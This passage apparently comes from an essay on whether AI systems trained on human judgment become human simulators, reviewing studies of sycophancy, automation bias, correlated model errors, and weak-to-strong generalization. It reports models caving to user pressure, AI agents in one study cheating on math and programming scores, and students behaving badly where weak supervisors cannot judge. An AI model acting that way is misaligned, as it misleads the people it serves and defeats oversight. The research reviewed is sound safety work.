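Instructing the models to put accuracy first cut the average rate of giving in to pressure from 33% to 5%, and GPT-6 Astra's overall failure rate to 3%. The instruction also made most models more likely to ignore or misrepresent users' feelings. But since a few sentences changed the behaviour so much, the models evidently had better answers available.

Telling a model to be accurate would help much less with an expert blind spot. If the model simulated a doctor from 1980, it would still give the answer that doctor considered accurate.

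A single wrong opinion from a user can change a small model's answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), at least one wrong opinion from the user changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 32.8% of the multiple-choice questions that passed the initial screening. An objection that offered no alternative answer had a similar effect on Llama, but affected two other small models less than a stated opinion did. Those two models may have been picking up on what the user believed, not just avoiding disagreement.

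### Raters who defend choices they did not make

The human judgments used in training may be shakier than people's explanations suggest. In a choice blindness experiment, a researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for the alternative and checks whether the person notices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran one on the average rater, using 50 people recruited online who compared pairs of AI responses as raters do for RLHF.

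Each of the 50 people chose the response they thought was better in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, with a prompt to explain why. People didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon, she praised it as specific and accurate.

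In 34.5% of the swaps, the person's explanation still matched the response they had originally chosen, so they remembered something of it. Only 21% of explanations clearly matched the swapped response, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Real rating systems don't normally swap answers, and people in the experiment could no longer see both responses. The texts were also short and unfamiliar, and little depended on them. So the 91% is not an error rate for training labels, and it doesn't show that people were wrong about which response was better.

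This still makes reported doubt a less reliable sign of error. If people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, then how confidently they explain their judgments is weak evidence that those judgments are sound. A model that learned to imitate their explanations would sound equally convincing whichever response it defended.

Wu also tested how wrong training labels affect reward models by randomly reversing up to half of the labels. The smaller of the two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy when 10% were reversed. But as the errors increased, the gaps between its scores for better and worse responses shrank. It became less confident overall and wasn't confidently wrong more often.

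This supports part of the objection about doubt. A model can learn to be unsure when raters make random mistakes, because their labels contradict each other. In a blind spot, everyone makes the same mistake, so the labels agree and the model can't learn doubt from them. Developers who looked only at which response scored higher would also miss much of the doubt the model did learn.

### When the model's endorsement is worse

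A human adviser can be as confidently wrong as a human simulator, but someone who asks several advisers may hear different answers. Suppose that 5% of specialists in the mid-1980s suspect that an infection causes ulcers. A hospital that consults 10 independently chosen specialists has a 40% chance of finding at least one who suspects infection (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 specialists, the chance is 64%. A model that always gives the majority opinion will never mention infection, however often the hospital asks.

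The dissenters may be cranks, as they probably often are in most fields, but the hospital can ask them for evidence only if it knows they exist. The harm comes from replacing a range of opinions with one answer. A simulator could avoid this by reporting that 95% of specialists blame acid and 5% suspect an infection, and then giving both sides' reasons. That would be more useful than interviewing 10 people.

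Asking a second model may not restore the lost disagreement. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on three sets of statements, and the two models agreed on wrong ones more often than chance would predict. Human specialists also share mistakes because they have read the same textbooks, so this doesn't show that models are worse in this respect. But a hospital shouldn't count two models as independent opinions.

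False precision can do damage even when every specialist gives the same answer. Suppose a trial of antibiotics would cost $1 million and be worth $50 million if an infection is the cause. The trial is worth funding if the chance of an infection is above 2%. Each specialist privately puts the chance at 5%, and in conversation they say they doubt it's an infection but can't rule it out. The hospital funds the trial. If the hospital had instead asked a model that predicts how many specialists would say no, the answer might have been "99% sure it isn't an infection". The hospital would have read this as a 1% chance of infection and rejected a trial with an expected value of $2.5 million.

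In that case, the model has added harm by removing doubt that people had. A model that reported the specialists' 5% would have served the hospital as well as the specialists did. If every specialist had been completely certain about acid, the model's certainty would have been no worse than theirs, provided that people gave it no more weight.

A doctor in 1980 would have been wrong about the cause of the man's ulcer, but she would have prescribed a drug that healed it for a while. If the model simulates the man instead of the doctor, it agrees with him that his boss caused it, and he may go without even that treatment.

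## How trust and repetition enlarge a human error

The man who blamed his ulcer on his boss will probably be surer of it once he gets the same answer from a model, because it seems like a second opinion from a system trained on far more medical text than he has read. But if the model was simulating him, its answer only repeats his own opinion.

The mild view depends on people not reacting like this. Its fourth condition is that people give a human simulator's answers no more weight than a person's and don't let those answers replace another check.

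### A second opinion that isn't one

Suppose a reviewer has read a program and is rightly 90% sure that it is safe to run. She then asks an AI system that she believes is right 99% of the time, and it answers "safe".

If the system reached its answer independently, she should become much more confident. Her odds that the code is safe were 9 to 1. The system is 99 times as likely to say "safe" about safe code as about unsafe code, so she multiplies:

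9 × 99 = 891

Odds of 891 to 1 are about 99.9%. She now puts the risk at 0.11% instead of 10%.

But suppose the system is a human simulator and she is the person it simulates. It says "safe" about any program she thinks is safe, including the unsafe ones. Its answer is equally likely whether the program is safe or unsafe, so she should multiply her odds by 1 and stay at 90%. The risk is still 10%, about ninety times what she thinks it is.

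She may not know which kind of system she has. Suppose there is some chance that it only repeats her view, and that otherwise it judges independently and is right 99% of the time.

| Chance that the system is repeating her | Risk that the code is unsafe after it says "safe" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of repetition makes the risk about eleven times what she would calculate by trusting the system completely.

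If she rewords the question, gets another "safe" and counts that as new evidence too, her error grows and her odds rise to 88,209 to 1. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a more general case, in which someone looking for a pattern starts with a hypothesis and updates on examples by the rules of probability. Her beliefs move towards the hypothesis that best fits the truth if the examples come from the world. But if an AI generates examples that fit the hypothesis she already has, she becomes steadily surer of it without getting closer to the truth. This can happen even if her only mistake is about where the examples came from.

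### Why visible skill invites the mistake

The reviewer presumably got her 99% figure from watching the system work. Perhaps it answered 1,000 questions that she could check and got 990 right. A human simulator could do just as well, since people know the answers to these questions, so she can learn very little from this record about flaws she can't see.

She may also have watched the system write in a minute a program that would have taken her a week. The system does have that ability, but in the vault example it belongs to the predictor, and the reporter's answers need not reflect the predictor's information. People rarely have to make this distinction with each other. A brilliant engineer who inspects a bridge normally tells you what she thinks of it, not what you would have thought.

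An experiment with radiologists shows how a good record can lead people to accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions attributed to a new but fictitious AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ten correct suggestions were evidently enough to gain the radiologists' trust at first, though a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose it after a while.

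Misplaced confidence does more damage when it leads people to cancel another check. Suppose the reviewer's company has 1,000 programs like hers, and the reviewer and the system have called them all safe. Inspecting a program costs $10,000 and catches 60% of unsafe programs, and each unsafe program that gets through costs $1 million. At a risk of 10%, an inspection prevents $60,000 of losses on average. At a risk of 0.11%, it seems to prevent less than $700, so a sensible manager would cancel the inspection.

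If the system is a human simulator, 100 of the 1,000 programs are unsafe. With inspections, 40 of these would have got through. Without inspections, all 100 get through, although the manager expects about one. The 60 extra failures are added harm.

Dropping a second inspection isn't always a mistake, though. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, 105,915 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the support of AI, which sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. Cancers that a single reader misses may appear before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports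 that cancers appearing between screenings were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that reading fewer scans twice did harm.

The Swedish software could take over some of the second radiologist's work because it contributed information of its own. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it correctly classifies about half of the cancers that appear between screenings, most of which radiologists missed. A model that simulated the first radiologist would have flagged the same scans she did. Cancer also becomes apparent eventually, so researchers can check the software against patients' outcomes instead of radiologists' beliefs.

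### Doctors and advice that is sometimes wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers studied it in aviation long before chatbots existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A human simulator can cause errors of commission by giving false assurance and errors of omission by staying silent.

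Good advice can make people more accurate overall while also leading them to abandon some correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. How they treated the advice depended heavily on whether it came with a citation.

| When physician and model disagreed | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
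|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and took the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and gave up the correct answer | 8% | 65% |

When advice came with a citation, the physicians were almost as ready to accept it if it was wrong as if it was right. Citations would do little to protect against an expert blind spot. For example, a model simulating a doctor in 1980 could have cited many textbooks that blamed ulcers on stomach acid.

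Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they came with visual explanations.

Other doctors have been much harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists had to judge whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to agree with it only 67 times. In 38 of these cases they gave up a correct answer, and in the other 29 they corrected a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make them switch to a wrong answer more often, though it seemed to make their errors larger.

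*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's reports and the notes of physicians who didn't. The physicians who received the reports evidently weren't copying them wholesale. We can't infer from this what they would have done with a report that was wrong in a way they couldn't recognise.

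People can also trust AI too little. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which GPT-4 diagnosed cases very well on its own, but doctors who had access to it did not do significantly better than doctors using conventional resources.

These experiments show that wrong advice from a machine sometimes overrides people's own correct judgment. They didn't test the same advice from a respected colleague, which might have swayed many of the same doctors.

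### Programmers who think their code is safe

The best-known evidence that AI help makes people overconfident comes from programmers. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and had 14 others work without one. Everyone could use the internet. Those with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks:

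| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the programming language C, gave mixed results. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those who trusted it most tended to write the least secure code. On the folder task, people with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from people with secure answers.

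The study was small, its participants were mostly undergraduates, and the model it used is now very old. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the effect on security was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Later experiments have not clearly reproduced the pattern. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, assigned 159 developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Among those whose programs worked, average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively. The differences favoured Gemini but weren't statistically significant. Developers with Gemini were about half as likely to store passwords insecurely.

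Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professionals do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot raised the share who got the harder task working from 45% to 91%. But nobody wrote fully secure code on either task, with or without Copilot, though most believed they had. Eight people said their code was insecure after working without Copilot, and three after working with it. That difference fits the older finding, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on how people rated their own work. Programmers seem to overrate the security of their code whether or not they have an assistant.

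Mousavi and colleagues also found that Copilot could fix some of the flaws it had left in participants' code. When they returned to the saved conversations and asked it to improve the code "based on security best practices", it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards, but it never mentioned several other serious flaws. Only two participants had deliberately asked it about security during the experiment. Copilot didn't tell the rest about flaws it could have corrected, and most of them believed their code was safe.

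An assistant can also remove a check without anyone deciding to. People who write their own code can think about security as they write and again when they review it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers using AI assistants and found that their security thinking moved from the writing to the review.

Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real sessions with coding agents and used an automated scanner to count vulnerabilities. Code that agents wrote almost entirely by themselves introduced vulnerabilities at 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone, though some of this difference may come from which jobs people gave the agents. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) fed random inputs to AI-written programs and to the standard human-written versions, and the AI-written ones failed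 less often. A programmer who trusted those AI-written programs not to crash would have been right, but many security flaws never cause a crash.

### Winning an argument without being right

An adviser can also gain influence by arguing well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which either an AI or a human tried to persuade each of 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

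The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and it still beat them by 4.1 points.

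In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised about 7p more per person, and the AI about 21p more.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human-length messages sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

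This result does not show whether people ended up nearer the truth. The researchers assigned the AI a side on each policy question and told it to persuade, so moving someone toward that side counted as a success even if the other side had the better case. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

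Since the listeners didn't know who was AI, trust in machines can't explain these results. A human simulator could hold the same opinion as a human adviser and still convince more people, if it supported that opinion with three times as many claims. But the simulator would usually be telling the person who asked what she already thought, and the AI's advantage over humans was smaller among people who already leaned its way. The advantage was 3.7 points for people who started fairly close to agreement and 8.7 points for those further away, perhaps partly because the first group had less room to move.

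The effect on opinions also faded. Among those who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. This is somewhat reassuring about politics, but much less so about a reviewer who has to decide this afternoon whether to run a program.

### One blind spot in a thousand places

Suppose 1,000 companies use a piece of software with the same hidden flaw. Each asks a different human adviser, who has a 5% chance of missing it. If the advisers work independently, about 50 companies miss the flaw and the other 950 can warn them. If all 1,000 instead ask the same human simulator, there is a 95% chance that they all hear about the flaw and a 5% chance that none of them do. A defender of the mild view could point out that the average number of companies that miss the flaw is still 50, but when the simulator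 misses it, no company can warn the others.

Companies could use different models, or have one AI write code and another review it. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. An AI reviewer with no answer key has to rely on what it knows, so if it would have made the same mistake as the writer, it will probably approve the code.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a way to measure this overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what we would expect from their accuracy:

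Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities that each assigns to the options. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. For example, if each is right on 80% of four-option questions, both will be right 64% of the time and will choose the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models being compared have that accuracy and agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

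Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark answers written by 39 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is justified, because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be more accurate. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

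In a separate comparison, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable of 130 models made more similar mistakes, even though they compared only models from different developers. They worry that as mistakes become harder to find, people will have AI do more of the checking, while the AI checkers become more alike. Their evidence is limited to correlations on multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old.

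More recent work gives similar results:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and slightly higher between models from the same company.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time.
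- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some wrong answers that each gave with high confidence. It compared them on only 46 questions, so this is tentative.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the kind of error matters as much as the number. One model's errors pass to another at a rate equal to the first model's error rate multiplied by the average chance that the second accepts such an error. Suppose two AI programmers each make a mistake in 10% of their programs. An AI reviewer accepts 20% of the first programmer's mistakes, which look odd to it, and 80% of the second's, which it would have made itself. Mistakes then get through in 2% of the first programmer's programs and 8% of the second's, even though both programmers make mistakes equally often.

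Models can share mistakes without simulating anyone, for instance because they learned from the same text. But if several models simulated the same kind of expert, they would share all of that expert's blind spots, even if different companies built them.

### Can people learn to discount it?

A defender of the mild view can reply that people also share errors and mistake each other's agreement for fresh evidence. If the reviewer had asked a colleague who trained under the same teacher, she might also have become too confident. To show that models are worse, someone would have to measure how similar people's mistakes are on the same questions, but Goel and colleagues measured only models. The case for added harm is stronger where a model's reputation is so good that people stop asking anyone else.

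The defender can also say that people will learn which answers to discount, and experience does seem to help. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than novices did. In Perry and colleagues' study, people with security experience copied 9.2% of the assistant's suggestions on the encryption task, and people without it copied 22.4%. But *From Preventive to Reactive* found that the generation of programmers an engineer belonged to didn't reliably predict how securely they worked with AI.

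*Trusting the Tool* mentions two practices from earlier research that also reduce over-reliance: deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation, and having explanations that make an answer easier to check than to work out alone. Neither would have prevented the reviewer's error. She had already made up her mind when she asked the system, and her mistake was to treat its agreement as new evidence. An explanation also can't help her check for a flaw she wouldn't recognise.

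People usually learn to distrust an adviser by catching its mistakes. They don't catch mistakes in a blind spot, so every answer looks like another success until something breaks, and perhaps even after that if nobody traces the cause.

The reviewer could instead reason about how the system works. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who knows that a chatbot may be flattering her and must work out both what is true and how much it flatters. Even if the reviewer has only a rough suspicion, say an even chance that the system is repeating her, she puts the risk at 5.3%, which is easily enough to justify the inspection.

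But if the company distrusts a system that is really a direct translator and is right 99% of the time, it will spend $10 million inspecting all 1,000 programs and find, on average, less than one that is unsafe.

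## Whether strong models copy their judges' errors

If the company's model isn't a human simulator, inspecting 1,000 programs to guard against one wastes money. Both sides of the dispute assume that a very capable model trained on human judgments would tell people what they already believe. That assumption is hard to test directly, because the testers would have to know where people are wrong. Researchers have therefore mostly studied a smaller version of the problem, with a weak model in place of the people.

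### GPT-2 teaches GPT-4

Burns and colleagues, whose warning about imitation is the best-known statement of the mild view, ran the experiment that started this line of research. They trained a small language model on correct answers, then used its labels on new examples to train a larger one. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

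The experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a piece of text is positive. In the chess task, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, they had to predict which of several chatbot responses a person would prefer, as reward models do in RLHF.

Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that a student recovered. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer vision model scored 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after learning from correct labels.

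Performance gap recovered = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. In chess, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as capable as they were, but almost nothing when it was very weak. Results were worst in reward modelling, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%.

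Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help everywhere, and it made smaller students slightly worse.

In almost every setting, the student gave better answers than its supervisor. If the same held for people supervising superhuman models, a company would end up above the human adviser baseline, and both sides of the dispute would be too pessimistic. But the poor results on reward modelling are worrying because that task is closest to how developers train models on human approval.

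### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

A student model can be more accurate than its supervisor and still copy many of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the student answers 75 correctly. The student might agree with 57 of the supervisor's 60 right answers and 22 of its 40 wrong ones. It would then have corrected 18 errors, copied 22 and made 3 new ones.

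The 22 copied errors leave a company no better or worse off than if it had relied on the supervisor. Only the 3 new ones could make it worse off, and it also gains 18 corrections. The company benefits overall unless the new errors are much more serious than the corrected ones.

In this example, the student agrees with the supervisor 79% of the time, but the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, so the student must share some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues saw this pattern often, in all three kinds of task.

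Burns and colleagues were also surprised to find that larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. One might expect larger students to agree more, since they have more capacity to learn another model's habits. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a larger model to fit, at least from a limited number of examples.

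This is encouraging, but the students got worse at resisting their supervisors' errors as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on reward modelling, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers.

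*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists theorists' main explanations for why students don't absorb every error their teachers make. The student may represent more than the teacher can, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop early. The paper adds that a student with a limited number of labels may be unable to reproduce its teacher exactly. A developer who trained for longer on far more human labels would weaken at least the last two of these protections. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the labels should imitate them perfectly.

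The student's improvement therefore depends on its failing to do what its training asks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) sets out a formula from earlier work that makes this precise:

Student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that has to be small for the formula to be useful. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.22. If the student copies its teacher, the misfit is zero and the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

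A student can also hold information that its answers don't reflect. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train a simple classifier on the internal activity of several models, to see how easily it could identify the truth. On some of the language tasks, the classifier was right 72% of the time with the original models and 78% after they had learned from the weak supervisor's labels. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Learning from the weak labels had apparently made the truth easier to find inside the models, even though their answers repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

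### Errors a student can predict

Some errors are easier to copy than others. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared three kinds, using science questions and simple classifiers that took a language model's internal features as input. They produced one kind, which the student could copy perfectly, by giving the supervisor only some of the features and the student all of them. They produced another, which the student could not copy, by flipping correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's.

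| Errors in the labels | Could the student predict them? | How the student did |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor lacked some of the student's features | Yes | Hardly better than the supervisor |
| Random reversals | No | Much better than the labels |
| Both | Only the supervisor's own errors | About as well as the supervisor before the random reversals |

The bottom row probably comes closest to human labels, which contain both slips and shared misconceptions. The student filtered out the slips and kept the misconceptions. A developer who only compared the student's accuracy with that of the labels would have seen a large improvement, and might not have noticed that the student had inherited every systematic mistake.

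Burns and colleagues then made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to each language question. The added sentence began "I think this is" and ended by asking the student for its own view. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6% on average, though results on a few tasks were still fairly good.

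This test is artificial, but a model that could predict people almost perfectly would be in a similar position, because it could work out the human verdict on any question without anyone writing it down.

Later theory supports the distinction between slips and misconceptions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical setting, that students can filter out a teacher's noise, but that anything the teacher structurally lacks limits how well they can do. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most theory assumes clean data, while in practice the teacher and the examples may share a bias, such as one linked to demographic groups.

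Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good a supervisor is. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied students that learn by linear methods, which inherit the errors they can represent and filter out the others. In two of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 6 when the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind it can represent, and 3 when they are not.

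They also prove that no number of unlabelled examples can reveal which situation one is in. In another of their examples, the supervisor and the student each make the same predictions in two possible worlds, and only the truth differs. Training reduces the average squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one world and increases it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. So a company that sees its model disagree with its experts needs some answers it knows to be right before it can tell whether the model has corrected a mistake or made one.

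### Nearly the whole gap, on small models

The amount of copying also depends on the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods on the task of predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

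One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong. It compares the label with the strong model's answer before training and considers how much that answer changes when the question is reworded. It then corrects the labels that seem likely to be wrong, trains the strong model on the corrected labels, and uses the trained model's answers to correct them again.

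If methods like this worked on frontier models, we would have much less reason to expect human simulators. But the strong model in this experiment had only 4 billion parameters and the weak one half a billion. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 in Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. The untrained model's preferences were too slight to correct the labels much. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would help.

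The agents also cheated on mathematics and programming problems. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the supervisor's labels or the student's knowledge. In programming, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. The researchers chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring system, so even the 97% may be somewhat too high.

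### How well models predict people

Burns and colleagues think their results may be too optimistic, because future models may copy human errors much more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to predict what GPT-2 would say, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what people think.

The results could also be too optimistic because GPT-4 had probably read people's correct answers to similar questions on the internet, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out something it had already seen people do. A superhuman model, by contrast, would have worked out some things that no person had written down. The experiment with photographs gives some reassurance, because the student had learned from pictures without labels and still beat its supervisor.

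Current models are not obviously good at predicting people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played each participant based on a description of their background and personality.

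When given a person's starting opinion, five of the six models showed no detectable overall bias in either direction. Their predictions for individuals were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Without the real starting opinion, all six failed. They portrayed people as too moderate and as changing their minds too often but by too little. Their rankings of the most convincing comments were essentially uncorrelated with the participants'.

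This is some evidence against the view that human simulation is easy, but it's weaker than it seems, because Pohl and colleagues set the models a harder problem than a human simulator has to solve. Their participants disagreed a lot about which comments were convincing, whereas people mostly agree in a blind spot. A model can predict that a doctor in 1980 would blame stomach acid for an ulcer without knowing anything else about her.

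The models in this study also worked only from written instructions and a description, while a reporter would learn from thousands of human judgments. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compared these two approaches for imitating individual annotators, people who label data and explain their labels. Models trained on an annotator's past work imitated that person much better than models given a description of the person or a few examples.

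It may also be easier to predict whether a person will object than why. *TellOnce* (2026) built a simulated user and compared it with five AI researchers who were supervising coding agents. The comparison covered 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when the researcher had said nothing. The simulated user stayed silent in 94% of the cases where the researcher had. Its score for deciding when to object, which combines missed corrections with false alarms, was 0.906 out of 1. But it identified the preference behind a correction only 66.8% of the time.

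A system that selects plans by simulated approval only needs to predict which plans people will approve, and it can learn to do this without understanding their reasons. In the programming experiment on RLHF, a rule that ran two simple tests predicted people's verdicts almost as well as another person did.

Larger models may also make smaller errors. Pohl and colleagues generally found this within a family of models, though not always. The result fits the expectation that imitation will get easier, but opinions about penalty shootouts, given on a five-point scale, are very different from expert judgments about code.

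### Behaving badly where the supervisor is unsure

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked for a worse problem than a student copying its supervisor's errors, in which the student behaves well where its supervisor can judge and badly where it can't. In their example, the supervisor recognises heroin and cocaine as illegal drugs but has never learned about methamphetamine. The student refuses to help people buy heroin but tells them where to get methamphetamine.

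In the main experiments, a weak model taught a stronger one, the student, to prefer harmless responses. Yang and colleagues then gave some students a competing goal. In one version, training directly rewarded the student for choosing a harmful response whenever it already leaned toward that response. In the other, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful responses, since being helpful can conflict with being harmless.

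A competing goal naturally makes a student less harmless. Yang and colleagues wanted to know where the new mistakes fell. They counted a model as knowing the answer to a question if, after training on correct labels, it was at least 75% confident in the right answer. Their deception score is:

Deception score = new mistakes on questions that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't / all new mistakes

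If the competing goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.3. In the reward modelling experiments, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the weakest model was the supervisor. The scores rose as the student became stronger or the supervisor weaker. The pattern was similar when the student received only the supervisor's choices and not its confidence.

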